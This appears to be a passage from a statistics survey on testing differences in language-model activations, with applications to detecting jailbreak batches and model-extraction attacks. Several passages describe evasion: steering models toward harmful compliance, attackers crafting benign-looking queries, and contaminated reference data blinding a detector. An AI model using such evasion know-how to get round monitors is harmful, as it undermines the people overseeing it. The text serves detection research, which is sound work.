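### Checking the spread first

Zhu and colleagues checked for unequal spread before interpreting their permutation test. They recorded activations across the 5,376 residual-stream dimensions of Gemma-3-27B for 19 descriptions of mood symptoms, 24 of bodily symptoms and 8 of suicidality. At each of 63 points in the network, they ran a test called PERMANOVA, calculating a ratio of the squared distances between groups to those within groups and using 9,999 shuffles to get a p-value. A companion test, PERMDISP, compares how far the descriptions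 in each group lie from their group's centre.

Zhu and colleagues interpreted the test for centres as evidence of different centres only at layers where the test for spread had a p-value above 0.05. Among those layers, the ratio based on ordinary distances between average activations was largest at layer 21, where it was 6.91. The p-value at that layer was 0.0002 for the centres and 0.43 for the spread. With other distance measures, the ratio was largest in layers 35 to 40, but the p-values for the spread there were as low as 0.057. They consider these layers less reliable and attribute part of the separation to differences in spread.

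The p-value of 0.0002 comes from the best of the eligible layers, so it needs a correction. Multiplying it by 63 gives about 0.013, which is still below 0.05. A more serious weakness is that a p-value above 0.05 does not show that the spreads are equal. With only eight descriptions in one group, the test might easily miss a difference large enough to matter.

A researcher can learn more by estimating the size of the difference. The total variance of each group is the trace of its own sample covariance matrix. For normal data, the relative standard error of this estimate is about

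$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{(n_i-1)\,d}},$$

where n_i is the number of prompts in the group and d the effective dimension. With 20 prompts and an effective dimension of 20, it is only about 7%, so a fourfold difference in variance would be unmistakable. However, two groups can have the same total variance and spread it over different directions. Comparing the two variances along each of the few dominant directions would reveal some of these cases, ideally with directions estimated from other prompts.

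### Benign-versus-benign splits

The most direct way to check a test's false positive rate is to run it on groups that don't differ, as Lopes and colleagues did with patients who had the same cancer. For activations, setting c = 0 in the earlier procedure for planting a shift does this, because the procedure then only splits a pool of benign prompts at random. If the test's false positive rate is 5%, as intended, the rejection rate over 1,000 splits should usually fall between about 3.6% and 6.4%.

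If the researcher runs the whole analysis on every split, the check can reveal problems that no formula accounts for, such as non-normal activations, rounding errors, coding mistakes, or a step that uses the labels before the test.

Random splits cannot show how unequal covariances affect the test, since both groups come from the same pool. The test with k = 49 could pass this check with a rejection rate of 5% and still reject a true null hypothesis 95% of the time in the example with 20 and 80 prompts. To check for this problem, the researcher can create a difference in spread. Doubling each vector's deviation from the pool's mean in one of the groups makes that group's variance four times as large. The population means stay equal, so any rejections above 5% come from the difference in spread. A sensible variance ratio to use is the one estimated from the real groups.

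Clusters can also make the check misleading. If the program splits individual prompts at random, paraphrases of the same request end up in both groups, and the rejection rate will be close to 5%. In the real comparison, all the paraphrases of a flagged request are in the flagged group, and the rate may be 27% or more. The random splits should keep each cluster together for this reason. If the benign prompts come from several data sets, comparing one data set with another is a stricter check, but a rejection may then reflect a real difference in subject or style.

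## Differences that a test of means cannot see

Two groups of activation vectors can have the same mean and still come from very different distributions. In each row of this table, every neuron has mean zero in both groups.

| Difference | Benign prompts | Flagged prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | One neuron, normal, standard deviation 1 | Normal, standard deviation 2 |
| Correlation | Two neurons, variance 1, correlation 0.9 | Variance 1, correlation −0.9 |
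| Tails | One neuron, normal, variance 1 | 0 for 99% of prompts, 10 or −10 for the rest |
| Clusters | One neuron, normal, variance 1 | −1 for half of the prompts, 1 for the other half |

In the last two rows, the variances are equal too. More prompts or projections do not help a test of means detect these differences, because δ = 0 implies Pδ = 0 for every matrix P. Unequal spread can distort the test's false positive rate, as described above, but this distortion is not a reliable way to detect unequal spread.

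### When the spread carries the signal

In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) argue that differences in spread matter for steering. Most steering methods add the difference between two groups' mean activations to a model's activations. Pham and colleagues model each activation vector in a layer as a weighted sum of many feature directions plus noise, where the weights can differ between groups in mean, variance or both. The difference in means misses a feature whose weight has the same mean in both groups but varies more in one.

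Their method, HiDRA, uses a random projection that increases the number of dimensions, typically to 8,192. It then applies a leaky ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a constant s between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma_s(t)=\frac{1+s}{2}\,t+\frac{1-s}{2}\,|t|.$$

The |t| term turns a difference in spread into a difference in means. If t is normal with mean zero, |t| averages 0.80 when the standard deviation is 1 and 1.60 when it is 2. With s = 0.5, the transformed group means are 0.20 and 0.40, although the original means are equal. Pham and colleagues use the transformed numbers to compute a steering vector, which they add before mapping the result back to the original space. A researcher could also run a test of means on the transformed numbers.

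They steered models towards complying with harmful requests and measured how often this worked on 100 such requests. Steering with HiDRA instead of the ordinary difference in means raised the success rate from 84% to 90% in Gemma-2-9B and from 87% to about 92% in Qwen2.5-3B, but only from 83% to 84% in Llama-3.2-3B. This is indirect evidence that spread matters. They assume in their model that the variances differ, and the nonlinear map also changes how the steering vector acts on each prompt, which could account for some of the gain.

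### What a failure to reject means

A failure to reject doesn't show that two distributions are equal. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) makes this point about a test of whether changing a prompt changes a model's answers. The test compares answers by a similarity score, so a failure to reject means only that it detected no shift in that score.

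With a random-projection test, a failure to reject is weak evidence even that the means are close. In the earlier example with p = 4,096, 50 prompts per group, k = 49 and Σ = I, suppose T_k² is 96, slightly below its average under the null hypothesis. By the noncentral F distribution, a statistic of 96 or less would occur only 5% of the time if Δ_k² were about 1.12, so 1.12 is a 95% upper confidence bound on the projected signal. Since the projection keeps about 1.2% of the squared shift, the full squared shift could be as large as 94, which would put the two means nearly 10 standard deviations apart.

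The conversion from 1.12 to 94 is possible only because the example specifies Σ. When Σ is unknown, an upper bound on Δ_k² gives no upper bound on δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, because the projection may have removed most of the shift.

### Evidence that the means are close

A statistic that uses all p coordinates gives a better confidence bound. Chen and Qin's T has expected value ‖δ‖², so adding 1.645 standard errors to T gives an approximate 95% upper bound on ‖δ‖². The standard error should include the extra variability that a shift of that size would cause. In the same example, T = 0 gives an upper bound of about 6.2 on the squared shift, so the means are at most about 2.5 standard deviations apart. If ten directions have variance 1,000, the bound on the squared shift in a low-variance direction rises to roughly 250.

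An *equivalence test* uses such a bound to decide whether the means are close. The researcher chooses a margin M, the smallest squared shift that would matter, and takes as the null hypothesis that ‖δ‖² is at least M. If the 95% upper bound is below M, the researcher rejects that hypothesis and concludes that the means are close. A small or noisy sample makes this conclusion harder to reach, whereas in an ordinary test it makes a nonsignificant result more likely, which researchers may mistake for evidence that the means are close. With 50 prompts per group and Σ = I, M must be about 9.4 for the test to reject the null hypothesis 80% of the time when the means are equal. Steering experiments can help researchers choose M, just as they help to scale planted shifts.

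*Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) addresses the related problem that tests for equality flag differences too small to matter. It gives each observation an outlier score and tests whether the new sample is substantively worse than the reference. This avoids some unimportant alarms, but it is not an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the new sample is no worse, and failing to reject that hypothesis doesn't show that it is true.

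Even a successful equivalence test of means leaves all four differences in the table above undetected.

### A few attackers in a large batch

So far, every flagged prompt has come from the same population. Someone monitoring a deployed model usually has a batch of incoming prompts instead, most of them benign. If a fraction ε comes from attackers whose mean activation differs from the benign mean by δ, the batch's mean is

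$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mu_{\text{benign}}+\varepsilon\,\mu_{\text{attack}},$$

which differs from the benign mean by only εδ. The projected signal is quadratic in the shift, so it falls to about ε²Δ_k². This is approximate because the attackers also change the batch's covariance. With 5% attackers, 1/400 of the signal remains.

In the example with Σ = I, one random projection needed a squared shift of 164 for 80% power. With 5% attackers, the attackers' squared shift would have to be about 65,600, which puts their mean 256 standard deviations from the benign mean. For attackers at the original squared distance of 164, the researcher would need about 2,200 prompts per group rather than 50.

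An attack far from the benign mean is easier to detect by testing prompts individually. In this example, a benign vector's squared distance from the benign mean averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of 91. Prompts from an attack with a squared shift of 1,000 average 5,096, about 11 standard deviations above the benign average. A test of the batch's mean would almost never detect a few such prompts. Batch tests are useful when attack prompts look ordinary individually but are unusually similar to each other.

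Dilution weakens the effect on the variance less than the effect on the mean. Mixing in a fraction ε of attackers adds ε(1 − ε)‖δ‖² to the variance along δ, which is roughly proportional to ε, while the squared difference between the means is proportional to ε². With a squared shift of 164 and 5% attackers, the squared difference between the means is only 0.41, but the variance along δ rises from 1 to 8.8. To exploit this, a test has to find the right direction in 4,096 dimensions.

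### Comparing covariance matrices

In *Tests for High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices Using Random Matrix Projection*, Wu and Li (2015) project both groups onto one random direction and compare the variances of the projected values. For normal data with known means, the ratio of the two sample variances follows an F distribution when the covariance matrices are equal. Because the difference may not show up along one direction, they repeat this for many directions and use the largest standardised log ratio.

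Comparing the two groups' variances along random projections works best when one group varies more in most directions. If the flagged group's variance is 1.5 times the benign group's in every direction, a one-sided test at level 0.05 on any single projection has about 40% power with 50 prompts per group.

The test has almost no power when positive and negative differences cancel. Suppose half of the 4,096 neurons have variance 1.5 in the benign group and 0.5 in the flagged group, and the other half have the reverse. Every neuron's variance differs between the groups by a factor of three. But a random direction mixes all the neurons, so the variance along it is close to 1 in both groups. The two variances typically differ by about 2%, while the sampling error of their ratio is about 28%. Even among 1,000 random directions, the largest true difference is about 7%.

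The test is also poor at detecting a large difference confined to one direction. Raising the variance along δ from 1 to 8.8 changes the variance along a typical random direction by about 0.2%. Random projections are therefore unlikely to detect a diluted attack through its effect on the covariance matrix, even though that effect is larger than its effect on the mean.

Ayyala and colleagues project to 5, 10 or 15 dimensions and compare the projected covariance matrices. This hardly helps when differences cancel, because each entry of the projected matrices still averages over all the neurons. They also report that Wu and Li's test rejects too many true null hypotheses, and that its error rate was very high when they repeatedly split 40 colon-tumour samples into two random halves. The normal approximation for the log ratio may be a cause, because it is least accurate in the extreme tails, and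 a maximum over many directions depends on those tails.

Other tests that Ayyala and colleagues describe estimate

$$\operatorname{tr}\big[(\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2)^2\big],$$

the sum of the squared differences between all the entries of the two covariance matrices. Squaring first prevents cancellation. In the example with variances of 1.5 and 0.5, this quantity is 4,096, about ten times the standard deviation of its estimate with 50 prompts per group. These tests also had incorrect error rates in Ayyala and colleagues' simulations, so a permutation threshold is safer. The researcher should subtract each group's mean before shuffling the labels, so that a mean shift doesn't look like extra variance.

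A covariance test can't detect the differences in tails and clusters in the opening table, since the variances there are equal.

### Kernel tests and the energy distance

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole distributions. It uses a kernel K(x, y), a function that measures how similar two vectors are, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)). If X and X′ are independent benign vectors and Y and Y′ independent flagged ones, then

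$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,K(X,X')+\mathbb E\,K(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb E\,K(X,Y).$$

With a Gaussian kernel, this is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The usual unbiased estimate from samples replaces the averages with

$$\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}K(X_i,X_j)}{n_1(n_1-1)}+\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}K(Y_i,Y_j)}{n_2(n_2-1)}-\frac{2\sum_{i,j}K(X_i,Y_j)}{n_1n_2}.$$

If K(x, y) = xᵀy, this is exactly Chen and Qin's statistic, which detects only differences in means. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, the two normal distributions in the first row of the opening table have equal means but a squared MMD of 0.577 + 0.333 − 2 × 0.408, or about 0.094.

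The *energy distance* uses distances instead of similarities:

$$2\,\mathbb E\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb E\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert.$$

The energy distance is also zero only when the distributions are equal, provided the average distances are finite, and it has no σ to choose. For the same two normal distributions, it is about 0.18. Shuffling the labels gives a valid threshold for each test, because the null hypothesis of both is that the distributions are equal.

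These guarantees can be misleading in high dimensions. When Σ = I and p = 4,096, the squared distances between prompts are all close to 8,192. The Gaussian kernel is nearly linear in the squared distance over such a narrow range. Replacing the kernel with −‖x − y‖² reduces squared MMD to 2‖δ‖², which depends only on the means. A kernel test therefore mostly measures the mean shift unless σ is small compared with the distances.

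In the earlier example, the groups' variances of 1.5 and 0.5 are swapped between neurons. With 50 prompts per group and σ equal to the median distance between prompts, a common default, the kernel test at level 0.05 rejects only about 6% of the time. The energy distance has about the same power, while the test based on squared covariance differences finds this difference easily. The kernel test and the energy distance can detect any difference with enough data, but they can have little power with a hundred prompts.

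One-dimensional comparisons take less computation. *Refereeing the Referees* (2024) found that tests built from them were about as sensitive as other multivariate measures on simulated data with up to 100 dimensions and on particle-physics data. With activations, the choice of directions matters because most random projections of high-dimensional data look nearly normal. Comparing groups along random directions can therefore miss clusters that are obvious along the right one.

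### Classifiers on held-out prompts

The linear probe with held-out prompts is a classifier test, and the type of classifier determines which differences such a test can find. For the two normal distributions with standard deviations 1 and 2, any linear score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A classifier that uses the distance from zero can classify about 66% of prompts correctly, and it can do much better when many neurons differ in the same way.

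*Debugging AI With Adversarial Validation*, a practical guide, recommends this method for comparing data sets and treats an AUROC of at least 0.60 as evidence of a difference. This fixed cutoff does not adjust for sample size. With 25 held-out prompts per group, an uninformative classifier exceeds 0.60 about 11% of the time, but with 500 per group it almost never does. The guide also warns that failing to detect a difference may be due only to the choice of classifier and features.

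Even a classifier that scores every attack prompt above every benign one has an AUROC of only 0.5 + ε/2 for separating a reference sample from a batch in which a fraction ε of prompts are attacks. At ε = 5%, the AUROC is 0.525, and reaching 80% power would take about 1,650 held-out prompts per group. Counting extreme scores would take fewer, because AUROC gives equal weight to every comparison, including those between benign prompts, which make up most of the batch. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025) also note in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* that classifier tests lose power when anomalies are rare.

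### Looking for a small crowded region

Grosso and colleagues' test, SPARKER, searches for regions where a batch contains more points than expected from a clean reference sample. Suppose a batch has 1,000 prompts, including 50 attacks, and all the attacks fall in a region that normally contains 0.1% of benign prompts. A clean batch of the same size would have about one prompt in that region, while this batch has about 51. That excess is easy to detect, even if the attacks hardly move the batch's mean.

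The difficulty is finding the region. SPARKER represents the density of the batch as the reference density multiplied by e^{f(x)}, where f is a combination of a few Gaussian bumps. Training adjusts their positions and heights to minimise

$$L=\sum_{x\in R}w\,\big(e^{f(x)}-1\big)-\sum_{x\in D}f(x),$$

where R is the reference sample, D the batch, and w a weight that accounts for their different sizes. The test statistic is −2L. The bumps begin wide, so they can respond to distant points, and become narrower during training. They also compete with each other, which discourages them from settling on the same region.

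A flexible search will also find crowded regions by chance, so SPARKER repeats the entire training on many batches without anomalies to measure how large the statistic becomes by chance. Using only a few bumps keeps these chance values lower. In one experiment, Grosso and colleagues mixed AI-generated lines into samples of 1,000 lines based on Dante's *Divine Comedy*, with the AI-generated share ranging from 2% to 20%. They ran the test on 384-dimensional text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

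### Detecting model extraction

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applies MMD to *model extraction*, in which an attacker sends many queries to a hosted model and trains a copy on its answers. Individual queries often look harmless, so the detector tests windows of 1,500 queries against earlier benign traffic. It uses text embeddings from a separate small model, not activations from the model under attack.

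They evaluated the detector on 14 pairs of attack and benign query sets. The table shows the share of windows flagged by the detector and by a method based on each query's Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the query is from typical benign queries, scaled by their covariance.

| Attackers in the window | MMD | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
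| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |

The squared MMD between benign traffic and a mixed window is proportional to ε², where ε is the fraction of attackers in the window, as is the squared mean shift. This helps explain why detection drops steeply when the share of attackers falls from 10% to 5%. Window size matters even more. In a comparison on five of the pairs, the detector flagged 74.4% of 1,500-query windows with 5% attackers, but 1.2% of 100-query windows.

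The detector could probably catch more attacks at the same nominal false positive rate if its threshold were calibrated on averaged scores. The threshold is the 95th percentile of MMD values between two benign batches, which should give a false positive rate of about 5%. But the score for a new window is an average over 20 benign reference batches, and averaging roughly halves its standard deviation. The threshold is therefore too high for the averaged score, which would explain the rate of 0.3%. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile raised detection at 5% attackers from 74.4% to 83.6%, with a false positive rate of only 1.6%.

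An attacker can also adapt by choosing queries that resemble benign ones. When Liu and colleagues did this, detection at 5% fell from 84% to 70% for one pair. Evading the detector this way also lowered the copied model's accuracy from 76% to 67%.

Attack queries in the reference data are a more serious problem. When they made up 1% of the supposedly benign reference queries, the detection rate for windows with 5% attackers fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5%, the detector flagged 62.7% of clean windows and only 0.3% of windows with 5% attackers. This is how a two-sample test should behave. It detects differences from the reference, whether or not the reference is safe, and here the clean windows differed from the reference while the windows with 5% attackers matched it.

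### Detecting jailbreaks from hidden states

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies batch testing to a model's activations to detect *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Filters that inspect prompts one at a time can miss attackers who keep revising a jailbreak until it passes. The proposed test instead compares the hidden states for a whole batch with an attack-free reference. It requires no examples of attacks, and because it adapts to the data, it isn't limited to a fixed direction.

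On a data set of jailbreaks for Llama 3, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also returns the features that distinguish the batch, so the researcher knows where in activation space to look. These features separated jailbreaks that wrap a request in an elaborate scaffold from those that make it directly. The two groups lie in nearly perpendicular directions, and the same division appears in benign data.

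Such a division further weakens a test of means. If half of the attacks shift activations by δ₁ and the other half by a perpendicular δ₂ of equal length, the average shift is (δ₁ + δ₂)/2, whose squared length is half that of either shift. If attacks make up 5% of the batch, the squared length of the batch's mean shift is 1/800 that of either shift. A test for crowded regions can detect each group separately.

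## What a rejection says about benign and flagged prompts

When a valid test rejects, the researcher can conclude, at the stated error rate, that the two populations of prompts have different mean activations at the chosen layer and token position. The populations are those the prompts were sampled from, so if the benign prompts come from one public data set and the flagged prompts from another, the conclusion is about those two data sets.

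Almost any consistent difference between two sets of prompts, such as in length, topic or punctuation, changes the mean activation, because the network computes its activations from the text. With enough prompts, the test is therefore almost certain to reject, and the harder problem is working out what caused the rejection.

No published study appears to apply a random-projection test of means to activations from groups of prompts. Most of the evidence below comes from linear probes and from directions fitted as the difference between two group means. This evidence is relevant because these methods mostly detect the same mean shift δ that the test is meant to detect.

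### A full stop can be enough

Llorente-Saguer fitted directions to harmful instructions from the AdvBench data set and ordinary instructions from Alpaca, after removing the final punctuation from every prompt. By the paper's count, 100% of the AdvBench prompts and 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts originally ended in punctuation, and a classifier that used only this feature separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. The count may be wrong, since it also gives 0% for XSTest, which includes questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?", but the confound is equally serious whichever set has the punctuation.

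The last token of the raw prompt is a full stop in one group and usually a word in the other. If the researcher records activations at that token, a test of means would reject even if every prompt in both groups were harmless.

Removing punctuation deals with only one such difference. Lee and colleagues matched their 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts by token count, which rules out length as an explanation but not phrasing or source. The harmful prompts came from three data sets and the benign ones from two others.

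Word choice alone can separate widely used prompt sets almost perfectly. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier on word counts from 400 prompts that researchers use to study evaluation awareness. Its AUROC on held-out prompts was 0.993. Words such as "choices" and "write" distinguished the classes, because one consists of multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests. The AUROC was also 0.993 for a standard pair of harmful and harmless instruction sets.

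Without the punctuation, Llorente-Saguer's direction still separated the harmful prompts in two other data sets from XSTest's safe prompts, which deliberately resemble harmful ones, with AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.975. Punctuation therefore can't explain everything the direction picks up. Llorente-Saguer still does not claim to have found the feature that the model uses to recognise harm, partly because different ways of recording activations gave such different directions.

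### Probes that fail on new data sets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) tested whether probes for malicious prompts detect harm or something more superficial. They recorded the last token's activations at the last layer of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and trained a support vector machine (a linear-style classifier) on one benign and one malicious data set at a time. Its accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same data sets. Simple classifiers based on counts of words and short phrases reached 84% to 100%.

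They then tested the probe on malicious data sets that were not in its training data. In another experiment, they trained it on the original malicious prompts and tested it on harmless rewrites with the same grammar, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. They also had a language model paraphrase these rewrites.

| Test prompts | Harmful? | Share the probe called malicious |
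| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench, not seen in training | Yes | 0% to 31% |
| AdvBench, not seen in training | Yes | 0.4% to 43% |
| Harmless rewrites of malicious prompts | No | 63% to 92% |
| Paraphrases of those rewrites | No | 0% to 17% |
| XSTest's safe prompts | No | 40% to 80% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on trigger words and on the way malicious data sets phrase their instructions. The harmless rewrites strongly support this, but the paraphrases are weaker evidence because the probes also classified most unfamiliar malicious prompts as benign. The probes may classify anything unlike their malicious training data as benign. Paraphrasing the harmful originals too would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

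The figures for unseen data sets may also exaggerate the failure, because they depend on a fixed threshold. If all the scores in a new data set are lower, a probe can miss most malicious prompts while still ranking them above benign ones. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that classifiers on raw activations still reached an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.912 when whole data sets were held out.

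When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, they answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each data set. A model can therefore have usable information about harm even when the difference in its activations between two prompt sets mostly reflects phrasing.

A test of means has the same weakness. It would probably reject in a comparison of the harmless rewrites of AdvBench with Alpaca, although neither set contains harmful requests. The rewrites are therefore a useful control. If their shift from Alpaca is about as large as that of the original prompts, the researcher has little evidence that harmful content caused the originals' shift.

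*Prompted to Discriminate* provides further evidence that part of the shift is specific to each data set. For Gemma, a direction learned from some sources of malicious prompts had an AUC of only 0.74 on a held-out source. The AUC rose to 0.93 when the researchers added an instruction after each prompt asking the model to classify it. In their main experiments, asking for a meaningless label, "A" or "B", helped about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign". They explicitly do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness.

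### Selection by a filter

Flagged prompts share whatever made the filter flag them, and this produces a mean shift even if the filter is useless at detecting harm.

To see how large the shift is, let s be the filter's score, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over all prompts, and let c be the vector of covariances between s and each coordinate of the activation vector. If the score and the activations are jointly normal, prompts with score s have a mean activation of μ + cs. Suppose the filter flags the top 10% of prompts. The flagged prompts then have an average score of 1.755 and the others −0.195, so

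$$\mu_{\text{flagged}}-\mu_{\text{unflagged}}=1.95\,c.$$

The difference in means is zero only if the score is uncorrelated with every coordinate, which is implausible when the filter and the model process the same text. For a direction whose correlation with the score is 0.5, the means are 0.98 standard deviations apart, whether or not the flagged prompts are harmful.

The problem is most obvious if the filter is a probe on the same layer, because the researcher has then sorted the prompts by their activations and a rejection only confirms that the sorting worked. A keyword filter is little better, because all the flagged prompts contain at least one of its keywords.

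Public benchmarks can have this problem too. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse too much, has one set of prompts that its moderation system judged toxic and another set that sound harmful but were judged safe. Tsatsos (2026) used both sets in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* and notes that the resulting conclusions concern the moderation labels, not an independent standard of harm.

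One solution is to have people sort the flagged prompts into harmful prompts and false alarms, and then compare the two groups. Both groups have passed the same filter, which removes much of the built-in difference, but harmful prompts may still have higher scores. Selection can also create new differences. For example, if the filter responds to both harmful intent and alarming words, the false alarms will tend to contain more alarming words than the harmful prompts.

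### Networks that have learned nothing

Suppose the two groups are positive and negative film reviews, and the test rejects. An untrained network could give the same result, so the rejection doesn't show that the network learned to represent sentiment during training.

The reason is easiest to see at the input of a network, where each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called an embedding. In an untrained network these vectors are random. If f is the list of token frequencies in a prompt and E the matrix with one embedding per row, then averaging over the prompt's tokens gives Eᵀf, leaving aside information about word order. The mean shift is

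$$E^\top(\bar f_1-\bar f_2),$$

where the bars mark the average frequencies in the two groups. This is a random projection of the token frequencies. It is therefore nonzero, with probability 1, whenever the two groups use any token at different average rates. If negative reviews contain "terrible" more often, the mean activations differ in a network that has never seen a film review.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) measures this effect. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity because they had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper's main sentiment experiment uses 1,000 sentences from film reviews to compare probes on BERT, a small language model from 2018, with probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

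Probes on every layer of the trained model classified sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The later layers did show an upward trend. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. It kept the trained embeddings of a small model, Pythia-160m, but randomised all the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and the output of the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear towards the end of the network. The model's later layers had therefore learned something about location, but much of the information was already in the embeddings.

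A researcher can make the same comparison for a test of means by running the prompts through networks with random weights and computing the statistic for each network. These statistics replace the shuffled ones in a permutation test, so a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 random networks. The averaged T_k² is more suitable than a plain squared distance because it doesn't depend on the overall scale of the activations, which may be very different in an untrained network.

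*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the trained activations as a comparison that takes less compute. This doesn't work for a test with Gaussian projections, because rotating the activations doesn't change the distribution of the test's result.

If the trained network does no better than random ones, it may still represent the concept. The result only means the words of the prompts are enough to explain a difference of that size.

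### Significance, size and accuracy

The p-value depends on both the size of the shift and the number of prompts, so it measures neither the size of the shift nor how well someone could classify individual prompts.

Suppose activations are normal with the same covariance in both groups, and the means are D standard deviations apart along the best direction. If this direction is known, scoring each prompt along it gives an AUROC of Φ(D/√2), as Tsatsos derives. With groups of equal size, the best possible accuracy is Φ(D/2). If 1% of benign prompts score above a threshold, a fraction Φ(D − 2.33) of flagged prompts do too.

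| D | Prompts per group | Test | Typical p-value | AUROC | Accuracy | Caught at 1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50 | t-test along the best direction | 0.014 | 0.64 | 60% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 500 | t-test along the best direction | below 10⁻¹³ | 0.64 | 60% | 3% |
| 3 | 50 | One random projection, k = 49 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 93% | 75% |

In the second row, the p-value is extremely small, but the detector is nearly useless. The third row uses the earlier example with Σ = I and p = 4,096. The groups in that example are easy to tell apart along the right direction, but the random-projection test rejects only about 7% of the time because the projection removes most of the shift.

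Even a high AUROC can be misleading when false alarms are a serious problem. Llorente-Saguer tested ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, and found an AUROC of 0.939, but the classifier caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Under the formulas for normally distributed scores, it would have caught about 45%. The problem is worse when attacks are rare. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, the detector in the last row of the table is right about only 7% of the prompts it flags.

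A researcher who reports a p-value should therefore also report an estimate of the shift. For a single projection and normal data, an unbiased estimate of the projected signal is

$$\widehat{\Delta_k^2}=\frac{n_1+n_2}{n_1n_2}\left(\frac{n-k-1}{n}\,T_k^2-k\right).$$

With 50 prompts per group and k = 49, a barely significant T_k² of 154 gives an estimate of about 1.06 for the signal in one random subspace, not the full signal.

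Another common measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the pooled standard deviation. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) calculates d for each neuron from harmful and safe prompts, and requires a value above 1 as one of two criteria for "safety neurons". With ten prompts per group and normally distributed activations, about 80 of 4,096 neurons would pass this threshold by chance, but almost none would with 50 per group. Small values of d can also add up over many neurons, as in the earlier example where each neuron shifted by 0.2 standard deviations.

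### Where the difference is, and what it does

Each of the k numbers in a random-projection test combines all p neurons, so a rejection doesn't identify any neuron or direction.

It is possible to convert the best direction in the projected space back into a direction w in the original one:

$$w=P^\top\big(PSP^\top\big)^{-1}P(\bar X-\bar Y).$$

The direction w has to be a combination of the random rows of P. In the example with Σ = I and k = 49, w would be about 84° from δ even with unlimited prompts, and two seeds would give directions about 89° apart. A researcher who wants a direction would do better to fit one, for example with a probe, and test it on prompts not used in the fit.

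Random projections can be a useful baseline for claims about where a model represents something. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) studies how closely a model's internal representations of demographic groups match survey data. It compares 1,024 attention heads with 1,024 random projections of the residual stream to 128 dimensions. In all six comparisons, the heads selected on some prompt templates matched the surveys better on held-out templates than the selected random projections did, for example 0.52 against 0.42 for age. This suggests that the heads contain something that an arbitrary part of the residual stream does not.

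Layers are also difficult to compare, because when several separate the groups about equally well, small changes in the sample determine which one separates them best. Noël resampled the prompts from a study of evaluation awareness and recalculated which layer gave the best separation. The best layer moved across 26% of the network's depth for the median model and 83% for the most extreme model. Correcting for the number of layers controls false rejections but does not make it more certain which layer is best.

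A rejection also does not show that the model uses the difference. Llorente-Saguer examined models from which others had removed the direction responsible for refusing harmful requests. The AUROC for separating harmful from benign prompts was within 0.003 of the original models' AUROC. Harmful prompts still had different activations, so the difference alone could not have made the original models refuse.

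To show that an activation affects behaviour, a researcher has to change it and observe what the model does. Interventions can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network with two internal units, A and B, that both copy an input of 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting A to 0 never changes the output, because B still copies the input, so A appears to have no effect. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which shows that A does affect it.

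### Matched pairs

Researchers can rule out many alternative explanations through the design of the prompts, for example by writing a benign counterpart for each flagged prompt that changes as little as possible. Let D_i be the difference between the two activation vectors in pair i. The null hypothesis is that D_i has mean zero, and the one-sample version of Hotelling's test given earlier applies to the projected differences.

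Taking the difference within each pair largely cancels anything the two prompts share, such as topic and format. If each activation has variance σ² and the correlation within pairs is 0.8, the variance of a difference is 0.4σ² instead of 2σ². The test also no longer requires the two groups to have equal covariances. However, 50 pairs give only 49 degrees of freedom instead of 98, so setting k to half the degrees of freedom gives 24 instead of 49. Alternatively, the researcher can get a threshold by randomly flipping the signs of the differences D_i, which is valid if swapping the two prompts in a pair would not change the distribution of the differences.

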